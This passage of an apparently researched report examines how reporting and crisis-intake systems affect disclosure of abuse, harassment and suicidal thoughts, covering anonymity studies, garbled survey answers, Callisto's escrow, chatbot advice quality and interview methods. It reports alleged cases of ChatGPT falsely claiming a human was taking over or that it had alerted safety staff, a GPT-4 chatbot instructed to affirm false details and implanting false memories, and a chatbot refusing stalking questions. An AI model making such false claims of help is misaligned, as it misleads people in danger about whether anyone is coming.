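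The first study is also a weak test of anonymity, because it was small and because participants answered under a code number and signed releases that let the researchers see their official forms. A cautious guardsman might have suspected that someone could connect the two. Lucas and colleagues describe a much larger study by Warner and others (2011), in which soldiers who answered anonymously reported two to four times as many symptoms as appeared on the official forms. Of the 3,502 soldiers, 1,712 volunteered to answer anonymously, and those with symptoms may have been more willing to take part. But even if every soldier with symptoms had volunteered, the rate among volunteers would have been only about twice the rate in the whole group (3,502 / 1,712 = 2.05), so self-selection can't explain a fourfold difference. Soldiers probably held back at least some symptoms because of where the official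 form would go.

Neither study tested the arrangement an intake system would use, in which a virtual interviewer's record goes to people with power over the person answering. Lucas and colleagues assured participants that nobody would watch the interview and that the recording would stay with the research team. Their results can't show how many of the extra disclosures participants would still have made if the recording had gone to the army.

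The Zimbabwean trial comes closer. Health workers made about twice as many reports of violence on a tablet as on paper, even though the tablet showed the research assistant whether they had disclosed any. If the workers understood this, much of a machine's advantage can remain even when people know that a human will see whether they disclosed. But the research assistant had no power over the workers' jobs or children.

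Of the experiments described so far, the most relevant to whistleblowing are those in which people took embarrassing problems to a human or an AI adviser. Eric So, one of the researchers, told Vereckey that an AI loses its appeal if people worry that a human will eventually see what they disclosed. The experiments did not vary who would read the answers, so this is a prediction. An employee who reports a manager also has more to fear from retaliation than from embarrassment. A direct test would invite employees to raise a concern with either a person or an AI, and tell half of each group that a named compliance officer would read it. If So is right, the AI's advantage should be smaller among employees who were told this.

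### Altering the answers so that a "yes" proves nothing

Another approach keeps the human listener and weakens the consequences. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tried this at a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh. Interviewers phoned 2,245 workers outside working hours and asked whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. They asked some workers directly. For the others, the recording system changed a random one in five "no" answers to "yes" and left every "yes" unchanged.

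Before asking the questions, the interviewers explained to workers that "if someone responds NO, the system will sometimes record the response as YES." If a supervisor saw the records, a worker could say that she had answered no and the system had changed it.

The alteration doesn't prevent an accurate count. Suppose 100 workers answer and 20 say yes. The system changes 16 of the other 80 answers, so 36 records say yes. Someone who sees only the records can work backwards. If *R* is the recorded share of yes answers and *π* the share of "no" answers that the system changes, then

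true share = (*R* − *π*) / (1 − *π*) = (0.36 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.20.

But nobody can tell which 20 of the 36 records are real. The chance that any one of them is real is 0.20 / 0.36, or about 56%. The protection is stronger when the harm is rarer, because the altered answers then make up more of the total. The table applies the same calculation to the factory's results:

| | Reported when asked directly | Estimated with altered answers | Chance that a recorded "yes" is real |
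|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 13.5% | 44% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 5.7% | 23% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 7.7% | 29% |

After statistical adjustment, the method raised reports of threats by 45% and nearly quadrupled reports of physical and sexual harassment. A person heard every answer in both groups, and the script said that the interviewer would know what the worker had said. For these workers, fear of what might follow seems to have mattered far more than fear of being heard. Friendly conversation about family and hobbies beforehand had little effect by itself, which fits this explanation, since liking the interviewer doesn't protect a worker from a supervisor.

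The researchers' model of the worker's decision explains why the method might work. A harassed worker says yes if

*B* + (1 − *π*)(*S* − *pK*) ≥ 0,

where *B* is the relief of speaking up, *S* the good that a recorded complaint may do, *p* the chance that the record gets out and *K* the cost of retaliation if it does. When she expects retaliation to outweigh the good, the second part is negative. Altering more answers helps in two ways. *K* falls because a "yes" is weaker proof that she complained. Silence also protects her less than before, because the system might record her as a "yes" anyway.

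In this model, a record can "get out" because the organisation acts on it. If a firm sends a supervisor for training the week after a survey, he may guess who complained, even if the firm keeps its files secure. An intake system has the same problem whenever someone acts on a report, and encryption doesn't remove it.

Some workers may have responded to the script's assurance that it was safe to report, rather than to the alteration itself, a possibility that Boudreau and colleagues also raise. A larger trial that they have since registered, *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (Boudreau, 2026), will compare higher and lower rates of alteration among a planned 5,377 workers and measure how well they understood the method. It will also collect reports of fatal accidents, which workers have no obvious reason to hide. If the method increased those reports too, that would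 suggest it produces false ones. The registration does not yet include results.

Even if it works as intended, the method is suited to counting cases, not to helping individual workers. A personnel officer who visited all 36 workers in the example would call on 16 who had said nothing was wrong. A worker who badly wanted help would look the same in the records as those 16. VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023) suggests that such records could justify sending a manager to training or reviewing his work more thoroughly, but that dismissal would need a separate investigation. This weakness may also make organisations that fear drastic cases more willing to ask about harassment, according to Princeton University (2023).

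Repeating the survey also weakens the protection. If the system makes a fresh random choice each month, there is an 86% chance that a worker in the example with two recorded yeses in a row really complained, and a 97% chance after three. The system could instead make one permanent choice for each worker, but then any record that changed from "no" to "yes" would expose a real complaint. A firm could reduce the problem by asking different workers each time.

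### Holding a report until someone else names the same person

Some people would report if they knew they were not the only one. In *This Could Change The Way Victims Get Justice*, an article about a new reporting service in New Zealand, the journalist Farrier (2026) observes from his own investigations that people speak more readily once they know others have been through the same thing. An *information escrow* is meant to give people this assurance without anyone having to come forward first. It holds a report and releases it only when a condition is met, usually that a second person names the same offender.

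Callisto, a US non-profit organisation, built such a system for sexual assault at universities. In its original version, a student could write a private, time-stamped record, send it to the university, or place it in escrow until another student named the same person. According to Callisto's *2017-2018 Academic Year Report*, students sent 13.7% of completed records to the university and placed 30.1% in escrow, so more than half went to neither. The match rate for records in escrow was 15% that year and 10% since 2015. At the 2017–18 rates, 100 completed records would have led to about 14 direct reports and four or five matches.

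Students chose conditional release about twice as often as direct reporting, which suggests that many were willing to come forward but not alone. The figures don't show how many would have reported directly without the escrow. Callisto also says that survivors who visited its website were six times as likely to report as those who did not, but people already thinking of reporting are more likely to visit the site.

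The chance of a match depends heavily on how many people use the system. Suppose a man has assaulted six people, and each has a one in 20 chance of entering his name. A victim who enters it has a 23% chance that at least one of the other five will too (1 − 0.95⁵). If each had a one in five chance of entering it, the chance of a match would be 67%. Until many people use an escrow, most users will wait without a match, and a user whose attacker had no other victims will never get one. Conditional release therefore suits partner violence poorly, where the danger may be immediate and nobody else may have anything to report.

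Callisto has since cut its ties with universities. According to Arrieta and Crivellini Eger (2026), the organisation found that universities put their reputations ahead of supporting survivors, and in October 2023 it opened a new version, Callisto Vault, to anyone with a US university email address. A survivor enters something that identifies the offender, such as a social media account. If two entries match, a legal options counsellor first checks that they are genuine, then contacts each survivor separately, explains the choices and puts them in touch only if both agree. The check is needed because assailants often enter their own details, perhaps to find out whether anyone has named them. Automatically notifying both parties to a match could therefore be dangerous.

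Callisto says on its page for university staff that 15% of entries matched during a two-year pilot. A law firm's article, *Callisto*, gives a much lower figure of about one in 40 survivors who opted into matching. The two figures may cover different periods, and one counts entries while the other counts people, but someone deciding whether to wait for a match deserves to know which is closer to her own chances. Callisto does tell users clearly that the new version is "not a reporting service", because it sends nothing to the university or the police.

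The Bangladeshi results raise a further doubt about waiting for a second complaint. Of the teams where at least one surveyed worker reported sexual harassment, only 8% had a second who did. The figure was 14% for physical harassment and 17% for threats. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that a rule requiring several victims would miss most cases.

That conclusion is too strong for the data, because the survey covered only about seven workers per team, out of an average of about 53 who were eligible. If 7.7% of a whole team had been sexually harassed, that would be about four people, and the seven surveyed would often include only one of them. So victims may be less isolated than they appear. But an escrow can also miss other victims, because it can match only the people who use it. It should be an extra option, and a person should be able to turn a waiting record into an ordinary report at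 any time.

### What changes people's willingness to take part

Services also need to know which facts about a system matter most to people. *Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies* (Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg, 2026) is a scenario study in which 157 people judged descriptions of research that would involve talking to a language model. The descriptions varied in seven features, including the sensitivity of the topic, who ran the model and how long the researchers would keep the data. This gave 864 possible designs, and each person rated 12 of them.

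People were more willing to take part when the researchers would anonymise the data and ask for explicit consent. They were less willing when more people would have access to the data or the researchers would keep it for longer. This suggests that truthfully stating who will have access to a report and how long it will be kept will put some people off using an intake system. However, joining a study is very different from reporting an assault, and nobody in the experiment had to disclose anything.

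Two results were less expected. People were no less willing to take part when a company ran the model than when a federal body did, and they were more willing when their data would help train or personalise a model. They may have thought this made the research more useful, or may not have considered that a model can leak what it learned in training. Alzughbi and colleagues conclude that ethics boards should insist on safeguards whatever participants seem willing to accept. The same should apply to reports of abuse, where a leak could do much more harm.

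### The notice before the first question

The script in Bangladesh is a useful model in some ways. It was short, explained what the system would do with each answer and named the one person who would know what the worker had said. But it also told workers that their answers were "fully protected". Researchers who wanted only totals could reasonably promise that, but an organisation that intends to act on individual reports can't, since the action itself may reveal who complained.

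A university that used software to take reports, with staff who read them the next working day, might show this:

> If you are in danger now, please call 911 instead of waiting for us. A computer program will ask you questions, and nobody is reading your answers as you type. A caseworker in the student support office will read them, with your name, by the end of the next working day. The caseworker will ask you before telling anyone else, unless a child is at risk or someone's life is in danger. Then we may have to tell the police or child protection services, even if you ask us not to. If we look into what happened, the person you name may guess that you reported it. You can skip any question, and we receive nothing until you press "Send".

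The second sentence matters most for disclosure because it truthfully tells people that nobody will react as they type. It also warns them that no help is on its way yet. The service would have to change the wording wherever its practice differed. For example, the last line is false if the software saves unfinished answers. The exceptions depend on local law and should name the duties that apply.

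The notice has to come before a person discloses anything, because she can't take back what she has already told someone. Callisto's report recommends explaining the risks and benefits of using a form and being open throughout the form. A service could repeat the main points beside the "Send" button, where she decides whether to report, and let her save or print her account instead of sending it.

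It is uncertain how much this information would reduce disclosure. In a small study, guardsmen reported a quarter fewer symptoms on the official form than on the anonymous one, a difference that could easily be chance. Warner's figures imply a drop of between half and three quarters, though part of it may be due to who volunteered. Losses of that size could wipe out a machine's lead. In Tokyo, for example, the paper form's lead over the nurse would disappear if a notice deterred a third of the women who would otherwise have disclosed. But someone talking to a nurse already knows that the nurse has heard her, so the nurse's figures include some of this loss. A fair comparison would give people the same information about consequences in both cases.

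A clear notice may also encourage some people to report. A student who assumed any mention of rape would go straight to the police could be relieved to read that the caseworker will ask her first. Others will stop at the notice but may still want help. In Warner's study, soldiers who answered anonymously also expressed more interest in receiving care. The page should therefore give the number of a confidential helpline that people can call without making a report.

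A service can measure how much its notice deters people from reporting and still hide nothing from anyone. It could randomly show people one of two truthful versions, for instance one that says "a caseworker" will read the report and one that gives the caseworker's name and photograph. It could then count how many people leave at the notice, how many start a report and how many send it.

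## Replying to a disclosure without false reassurance

Someone who discloses a harm may decide what to do that night based on the reply. *False reassurance* means leading her to believe, wrongly, that she is safe, that someone has heard her or that help is coming. A reply can do this most obviously by playing down the danger, but also by recommending something that sounds protective but puts her at greater risk, or by claiming that a person knows about her report when nobody does. Researchers have tested chatbots mainly for bad advice, while the evidence about false claims of human help comes mostly from lawsuits.

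### Advice for people facing stalking or surveillance

Two papers from 2026 tested chatbots on technology-enabled abuse, such as an ex-partner tracking a woman's phone or reading her messages. A good answer needs technical knowledge and some thought about what the abuser will do next.

In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) took questions from survivor interviews, Reddit and Quora and put them to four systems. Two were general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and two were chatbots for victims of partner violence, Ruth and Aimee. The US National Domestic Violence Hotline recommends Ruth. Two researchers checked all 139 of GPT-4o's answers to victims' questions, and 43 answers from each of the other systems, against guidance from victim-support organisations and other authoritative sources. They judged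 86% of these answers inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe in some respect. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 54% for GPT-4o to 74% for Aimee, even though the prompts emphasised the victim's safety.

In *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 50 questions from a Reddit forum on stalking. In September 2025, they put the questions to the free public versions of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two chatbots for victims of domestic violence, Ruth and HopeChat, all with default settings. Two coders compared the 250 replies with reference answers. Only 16.8% of the replies covered everything essential, and another 44.8% were correct but incomplete. In 19.6%, at least one recommendation could have increased the danger or destroyed evidence.

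Prakash and colleagues could count an answer as unsafe for leaving out an important warning, whereas the 19.6% covers only replies that recommended something harmful. The two figures therefore don't show that unsafe answers fell from more than half to a fifth as models improved. Tabassum and colleagues also rated whether replies took account of risks such as escalation, and 44% of Ruth's replies did not. That rating is closer to Prakash and colleagues' measure. AI companies have since released stronger models, and neither paper can show how often those make the same mistakes.

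The chatbots were not clearly worse than the other places people look for help. Tabassum and colleagues found damaging advice in 17.3% of the relevant web pages that Google returned and in four of 30 relevant Reddit threads. The gap between chatbots and web pages could easily be due to chance. But a web page gives every reader the same advice, while someone who has described her situation to a chatbot may assume that its answer takes it into account.

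HopeChat seemed to give less unsafe advice partly because it gave little advice overall. More than half of its replies contained no substantive technical guidance, and it declined to answer questions about stalking if they did not mention domestic violence. If a service counted only harmful recommendations, a chatbot that gave no advice would get the best score.

In the same tests, some answers played down the danger. Asked about hidden cameras or trackers, Claude suggested that feeling watched might reflect a mental health condition before it addressed the possibility that someone was watching. Prakash and colleagues also found ten cases in which the systems listed signs of spyware, such as static on calls or strange texts, that the researchers had not found reliable in their own work with survivors. A woman who hears no static may wrongly conclude that her phone is clean. The systems often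 left out a better clue, that the abuser knows too much about what she does on her phone.

Users' confidence in an answer is a poor check on its safety or quality. In a survey of 114 survivors of such abuse, participants were on average most confident about following Aimee's answers, although Aimee had the highest share of unsafe ones. They were no more confident in answers that the experts considered faultless, though there were only 22 of those. Survivors did notice some dangers, and they mentioned the fear of retaliation in 72 comments. One participant wrote that getting her own phone plan would be hard because her spouse paid the bills and might demand to know why she wanted it.

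### Why correct advice can alert an abuser

One question in the study by Prakash and colleagues came from a woman whose ex-husband had put tracking software on her devices. Advice from the chatbot, Ruth, included backing up her data and then performing a factory reset. This is standard advice, and a reset removes most such software. But if the ex-husband has been following her location on a map, he can guess when it stops updating that she has found the software, and perhaps that she is planning something he would want to prevent. The reset may also erase evidence she needs for the police or a court. If the software shows him her screen, he may read her question and the chatbot's answer before she acts.

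A safer answer might include the same step, but later. She would first use a device he can't reach, such as a public library computer, to contact a victim advocate. Together they could record the evidence and plan for his reaction before deciding whether to remove the software. Tabassum and colleagues similarly recommend that systems separate low-risk steps from those that an abuser might notice or that the victim can't undo.

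Putting every warning into every answer would risk overwhelming survivors, who described answers as overwhelming 71 times in the survey. One of Ruth's replies ran to 692 words. A chatbot can shorten its answer by first asking the most important question, such as whether the abuser has access to the phone they are using. Both papers evaluate only single answers to single questions, so they don't show how well the systems would do in a longer conversation.

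Advice that suits most people can be dangerous for reasons other than surveillance. Fortune's *Chatbots* records that the US National Eating Disorders Association replaced its helpline staff with a chatbot in May 2023. The association withdrew it within days, after users said it had given them weight-loss advice. Such advice is ordinary for many adults but can seriously harm someone with an eating disorder.

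Advice that sounds kind or sensible can do harm after a disclosure of sexual assault or child abuse. Suggesting a shower and some rest to someone who has just been raped can lead them to wash away forensic evidence. "Tell your parents" is dangerous advice for a child whose father is the abuser, though it would be sensible if she were being bullied at school. A chatbot may also fail to recognize that it is talking to a child. In the tests by Tabassum and colleagues, Gemini made the opposite mistake and treated one person as a minor without evidence. Error rates for stalking questions can't be assumed to apply to these other harms, so a service should have specialists in each one test its replies.

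### Replies to suicidal thoughts

Fortune (2025) describes a test by the researcher McBain of how three chatbots answered questions about suicide, ranging from general questions about statistics to requests for methods. The chatbots regularly refused to answer the six riskiest questions and generally suggested a friend, a professional or a hotline instead. They were less consistent when a dangerous question was slightly indirect, and ChatGPT answered some questions that McBain thought it should have treated as warning signs.

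A chatbot should refuse a request for a suicide method, but refusal is a poor measure of how well it handles a disclosure. In one of McBain's medium-risk questions, someone reports having suicidal thoughts and asks for advice, and a bare refusal would give that person no help. Tests of an intake system should check whether it asks about immediate danger and offers a way to reach a trained person straight away.

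Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes how Sophie Rottenberg confided in the chatbot before her death. An expert from the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health told the broadcaster that people who intend to die need a human trained in assessing suicide risk who can get them into care. Rottenberg's mother believes that without ChatGPT her daughter would have said more to her best friend, her therapist or her parents. Nobody can know whether she would have, and many people hid suicidal thoughts long before chatbots existed. But a conversation could make telling a person feel less necessary even if every reply in it were kind and accurate, and tests of single replies can't detect that danger.

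### Two lawsuits about human help that never came

On 6 November 2025, two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits in California against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In two of them, the families allege that ChatGPT gave the false impression that people would step in.

Joshua Enneking, a 26-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in August 2025. According to Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), he had asked ChatGPT what would lead its human review system to report a chat, and it replied that escalation to the authorities was rare and "usually only for imminent plans with specifics". His mother alleges that on the day he died, he spent hours giving ChatGPT such details and waiting for help. Tech Justice Law alleges in *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* that no human review system existed.

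Tech Justice Law says ChatGPT told Enneking that such details would bring police intervention. The quoted words are weaker, because "usually only for" sets a condition without promising anything. But a man hoping for rescue could easily have taken them as instructions. Even the weaker version was probably misleading. Later that month OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy (Los Angeles Times, 2025). If that was already the policy when Enneking asked, no amount of detail would have led the company to call the police.

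Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old from Texas, died by suicide in July 2025. CNN's reporters read his conversations with ChatGPT from the hours before his death and excerpts from earlier months, so the complaint is not the only evidence that the messages existed. *You’re not rushing. You’re just ready* (Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera) reports that he wrote early that month about not wanting to exist. ChatGPT replied, "i'm letting a human take over from here", and said this human was trained to support him. When he asked whether it could really do that, ChatGPT answered that it could not, and that the message appeared automatically when a conversation became heavy.

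On the night he died, ChatGPT sent a similar handover message after more than four hours of conversation about suicide. His parents allege that no such feature existed. ChatGPT did not give him a crisis hotline number that night until the reply after that message.

In another of the seven cases, Allan Brooks, a Canadian, alleges that ChatGPT drew him into a delusion about a mathematical discovery. When he realised this, he asked it to alert OpenAI's safety staff. By his account, it replied that it had, although it had no means of contacting them. The Social Media Victims Law Center says a support agent who later answered his emails acknowledged a "critical failure in the safeguards".

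OpenAI told CNN that the Shamblin case was heartbreaking and that it was reviewing the filings. It also said that in October 2025 it had updated ChatGPT's default model to recognise distress better and guide people towards real-world support. In the statements CNN quotes, the company does not address the handover message. (A later section covers Trusted Contact, a feature OpenAI has since introduced.)

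No court had ruled on these allegations when a San Francisco judge agreed on 3 February 2026 to coordinate twelve cases, including both of these. The order, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), put them on hold until a trial judge was assigned. The number had grown to 33 by 1 December 2026, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families were then still waiting to learn whether the law could hold the company responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. A later section covers the separate legal question of whether a company must act on what users tell its chatbot.

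### How a model comes to claim that someone is on the way

In crisis-line transcripts, novels and customer-service chats, people who hear of an emergency often reply, "I'm getting someone to help you". A language model trained on such text may produce the same sentence because it is likely to come next in the conversation. A hotline worker saying this knows whether she has just called someone, but the model has no information about what happens outside the conversation unless the surrounding software supplies it.

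Bayes' rule shows how little such a sentence is worth. Let *E* be the event that a caseworker has received the report, and *M* a message from the model claiming that she has. Then

odds of *E* after reading *M* = odds of *E* beforehand × P(*M* if *E*) / P(*M* if not *E*).

If the model has no information about *E*, it is equally likely to write *M* whether or not *E* is true. The fraction is then 1, and the message should not change anyone's estimate of how likely *E* is. Suppose 30 in every 100 reports have reached a caseworker by the time the model replies. If the model says every time that the report has reached a caseworker, 70 of its 100 claims are false. In a product with no way of reaching a caseworker, all 100 are false.

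The same applies when a model describes its own system. ChatGPT may have been correct when it told Shamblin that the handover message appeared automatically, but he had no way to tell which of its two statements to believe. If it was correct, someone at OpenAI had written or approved a false message in advance, and the fault lay in the product's design rather than the model's choice of words.

Giving the model accurate information reduces its errors but does not eliminate them. Suppose the software gives the model a record of whether a caseworker has received each report, and the model misstates this in only 2% of cases. Among 1,000 reports that nobody has received, 20 people would still read that someone had. Ordinary software can avoid this by displaying a fixed sentence about an event only after that event has happened. The model can still write questions and respond to what the person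 wrote, but it should not write the statements about what has happened to the report.

### Matching each statement to an event

The rule that follows is that any statement about delivery, reading or action should come from an event that the system has verified. For the university in the previous section's example, the statements might work like this:

| What the screen may state | What must happen first |
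|---|---|
| "We have saved your report." | The database confirms that it has stored the report. |
| "The student support office has received it." | The office's case system returns a receipt. |
| "A caseworker has opened it." | A caseworker logs in and opens the file. |
| "Maria Lopez has read it and is handling your case." | She confirms this herself. |
| "She has called the police." | She makes the call and records it. |

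Each statement about a report's progress needs its own event because a report can get stuck at any point. An email can reach an inbox that nobody checks over the holidays, and a caseworker can open a file by accident and close it without reading it. So a reply should say that someone "has read it" only after a person confirms this, rather than as soon as someone opens the file.

Promises need a different check because they concern things that have not happened yet. A service should promise a reply by Monday only if it has assigned someone to send it, and its software should notify both the staff and the person who reported if Monday passes without a reply. Descriptions of policy, like the one Enneking allegedly received, should come from text that the responsible staff have approved.

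People also make promises they don't keep. Futurism's *Stalker's Best Friend* describes a lawsuit in which a woman alleges that in November 2025 she sent OpenAI evidence that a ChatGPT user was stalking her. The company reportedly called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and promised to look into it, then failed to follow up. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI responded to the suit by saying it had suspended the relevant accounts and was reviewing the filing. If her allegations are right, the company's reply left her no better protected, and a service needs the same deadline checks for its staff as for its software.

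Telling a desperate person "nobody has read this yet" could make her feel abandoned, and no study described here has measured that risk. But someone who believes that help is on its way may stop looking for it, as Enneking's family alleges he did. The truth is also easier to bear when the reply suggests something to do at once, such as calling a helpline where a person will answer.

### A bad acknowledgement and a better one

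Suppose a student submits a report to the university at 11.40 pm on a Friday. She writes that her ex-boyfriend has turned up at three places she had told nobody about, and that she thinks he is tracking her phone. The table compares two replies line by line:

| Bad | Better |
|---|---|
| "You're safe now." | "We don't know whether you are safe. If you are in danger now, call 911." |
| "I've alerted our team, and someone is looking at this." | "We saved your report at 11.40 pm on Friday. Nobody has read it yet." |
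| "Someone will be in touch very soon." | "A caseworker will read it by 5 pm on Monday. If that doesn't happen, we will tell you on this page." |
| "He may just be worried about you." | "You wrote that he has turned up at three places you had told nobody about." |
| "Delete any tracking apps right away." | "Removing a tracker could show him that you have found it. If you can, talk to an advocate first, on a phone he can't check." |
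| "I'm always here for you." | "You can talk to a person tonight on the helpline below." |

The university can't know whether she is safe, so the better reply begins with what to do if she isn't. She learns from the next two lines that she will be on her own until Monday unless she contacts someone else, and she needs to know this to plan her weekend. "Very soon" could mean ten minutes or ten days, and she might stay at home waiting for a call.

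The fourth line repeats her account without interpreting it, so she can see what the system recorded and correct any mistakes. The interviews by Cao and colleagues suggested that this may also make her feel more understood than a sympathetic phrase would. The advice about the tracker is general enough to be useful before anyone has assessed her case, and it leaves the decision to her. The helpline in the last line must be staffed at that hour, because otherwise the line would be false reassurance too.

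The service must also consider where she will see the reply. If her ex-boyfriend can read her phone, he could learn from an email headed "Your stalking report" that she has made one. The acknowledgement should therefore appear only on the page where she made the report, unless she has chosen another safe way to receive it.

The university can test this before opening the service. Staff could submit invented reports, including some at night and some with the connection to the support office switched off, then compare every on-screen statement with the system's log. After launch, they could search a sample of conversations for phrases such as "I've alerted" or "someone is on the way" and check each one against the log. Any claim without a matching event is a fault they need to fix, even if the person reporting never noticed it.

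## Taking down the account without distorting it

The questions someone answers while reporting can change what she remembers as well as what she writes. A disciplinary panel or a jury may later compare her first account with what she says in person, so a wrong detail from the software can discredit a true report.

People partly rebuild a memory each time they recall it, and things they have heard since can get into the new version. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) describes a classic experiment by Loftus and Palmer, in which participants watched film of a car accident and estimated the speed. Their estimates depended on whether the question used "hit" or another verb, such as "contacted". Suggestion can go much further. In a recent repeat of another well-known experiment, 35% of participants reported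 a memory of getting lost in a shopping mall as children, an event the researchers had made up. No intake system should set out to plant a memory, as those researchers did, but anyone writing a question can choose a loaded verb by accident.

The standard remedy is to ask for the whole story first. The interviewer starts with an open invitation, such as "Tell me everything you remember, from the beginning", and doesn't interrupt. She then asks about things the person has mentioned, in the person's own words: "You said he followed you. What happened next?" She saves narrow questions for last, and asks "What colour was the car?" only if the person has mentioned a car. She must always accept "I don't know" as an answer.

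Asking the same narrow question twice is risky because it can suggest that the first answer was wrong. Asking "Is there anything else you remember?" doesn't have this problem. The nurses in Tokyo also avoided it when they asked about violence again later in a pregnancy, because the later rounds covered a new period.

### A chatbot that confirmed wrong answers

Chan and colleagues tested the effect of suggestions made by software. They showed 200 adults, recruited online, a silent security video of an armed robbery at a shop. A quarter had no interview. The others answered the same 25 yes-or-no questions in a survey form, from a scripted chatbot, or from a chatbot that used the language model GPT-4 to react to each answer. Five of the questions contained a false detail. One asked about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

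All four groups then answered questions about what they had seen, once in the same session and again a week later. On average, they claimed to remember the following shares of the five false details:

| Interview | Same session | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Language model | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The 36.4% is the average number of false details (1.82) divided by five, though the paper in places describes it as a share of users.

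The scripted chatbot did not mislead people significantly more than the survey form, so the chat format probably mattered little. The language model's reactions did more damage, and the researchers had instructed it to treat the false details as correct and to tell people who disagreed that their answers did not fit the evidence. One participant wrote that they weren't sure any robber had a tattoo. The model replied that this did not match "the records we have", and the participant later reported seeing a tattoo.

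The experiment therefore shows how much harm a badly instructed chatbot can do, but not how often an ordinary one would mislead people. Still, language models tend to agree with their users, and a designer who tells one to be "supportive and validating" might unintentionally get some of the same reactions. An intake system should never tell people that an answer is correct, because it can't know.

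In the group without an interview, false memories nearly doubled over the week, and the gap between this group and the one interviewed by the language model shrank from about 26 percentage points to 16. The increase was probably in part because the first round of follow-up questions had asked about things like the tattoo, and some people later mistook the idea for a memory. So even a plain yes-or-no question may plant a detail that no one had mentioned before.

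The false details in this experiment were minor details of a stranger's robbery. A woman is much less likely to become confused about whether her husband hit her. But she might become confused about which day it happened or who closed the door, and lawyers often attack an account on such points.

### Chatbots that ask more carefully

*Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (Dando and Adam, 2025) tested a chatbot designed to avoid these problems. ChatCharlie asks a planned series of questions based on police guidance on taking a short first account. Ninety adults watched a one-minute film of a shop robbery. Within ten minutes, a third of them gave a first account to ChatCharlie and a third to a human interviewer, while the rest gave none. A week later, an interviewer questioned everyone in person.

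In the first account, people gave ChatCharlie an average of 37.0 correct details and the human interviewers 39.5. The data were about 3.7 times as likely if the two methods were equally good as if they differed, which is moderate evidence of no difference. A week later, the ChatCharlie group recalled 56.7 correct details and the in-person group 52.5, compared with 38.2 for people who had given no first account. Taking a careful account early therefore seems to protect memory, whether a person or a machine asks the questions.

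The results for errors are less clear. The ChatCharlie group made more errors than the in-person group in the later interview (6.6 compared with 4.4), mostly when answering specific questions. According to the paper's text, both groups that had given a first account invented fewer details than the group that had not, but in its table the in-person group invented the most. The human interviewers also followed a fixed script, so a skilled interviewer free to ask follow-up questions might have done better than ChatCharlie.

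*Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers* (2025) reports an experiment in which 78 children aged six to eight watched a video that included behaviour someone could mistake for abuse. They then answered questions either written by ChatGPT and presented by a researcher, or asked by an untrained human interviewer. Children gave about as many correct details in both groups. Those questioned by ChatGPT gave less false information in total, but no less per question, so ChatGPT's advantage came from asking fewer questions. This suggests that an intake system should stop asking once it has what staff need to act.

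A follow-up with two experiments had mixed results. In the first experiment, children talked more and gave more detailed answers when a model led the interview, according to HEUNI's *Academic article on AI and child witness interviewing* (2026), a summary by a crime-prevention institute in Helsinki. But the paper itself, *Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children* (2026), reports weaknesses in the questions that models came up with on their own and cautions against letting models interview children unsupervised.

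### Spot and the cognitive interview

Some of this research has led to products such as Spot, a chatbot for recording workplace harassment and reporting it to an employer, anonymously if the person prefers. *In the MeToo era a chatbot can help people report workplace harassment*, an article by Spot's makers in The Conversation, describes its use of the *cognitive interview*. The interviewer asks a witness to picture the scene again and report everything, however trivial, and avoids leading questions. Spot then produces a time-stamped document for the employee. The employer can send follow-up questions in the same style, even to someone who has stayed anonymous, according to the makers' article in Behavioral Scientist, *The System for Reporting Sexual Harassment Is Broken*.

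The evidence for the method is better than the evidence for the product. The company reports in *The secret to better HR investigations*, on its website, that people gave more details to the chatbot than in open text forms or emails. That is plausible, because a blank form has no follow-up questions. But the extra details could be right or wrong, and real harassment is seldom recorded, so they are hard to check. Dando and Adam could check accuracy because they had the film, but watching a shop robbery is very different from being harassed by a manager.

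Julia Shaw, a memory researcher who co-founded Spot, told the Law Society that in experiments, introverted interviewers generally don't create false memories, probably because people have to trust an interviewer before they will go along with leading questions. If she is right, the warmth that helped children say more could also make leading questions more harmful. Designers who make a chatbot friendlier should therefore check its questions more strictly.

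### An AI tool that wrote victims' statements

Software can distort an account when writing it up, even if the interview goes well. Hertfordshire Constabulary, an English police force, interviews some domestic abuse victims by video call. It tested a tool called ADA, which transcribed these calls and drafted a witness statement in two or three minutes. The officer then corrected the draft, and the victim signed the final version.

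*An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025), from the Open University, compared 14 statements by ADA with eight by officers. The statements came from test transcripts and closed cases, and the evaluation covered only version 1 of the tool.

The officers' statements were easier to read. They averaged 63.1 on the Flesch reading-ease scale, where 60 to 70 counts as plain English, compared with 53.1 for ADA's. Most of the statements described different incidents, but the gap was similar in two pairs that described the same ones. The formula for the score shows where the difference came from:

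score = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).

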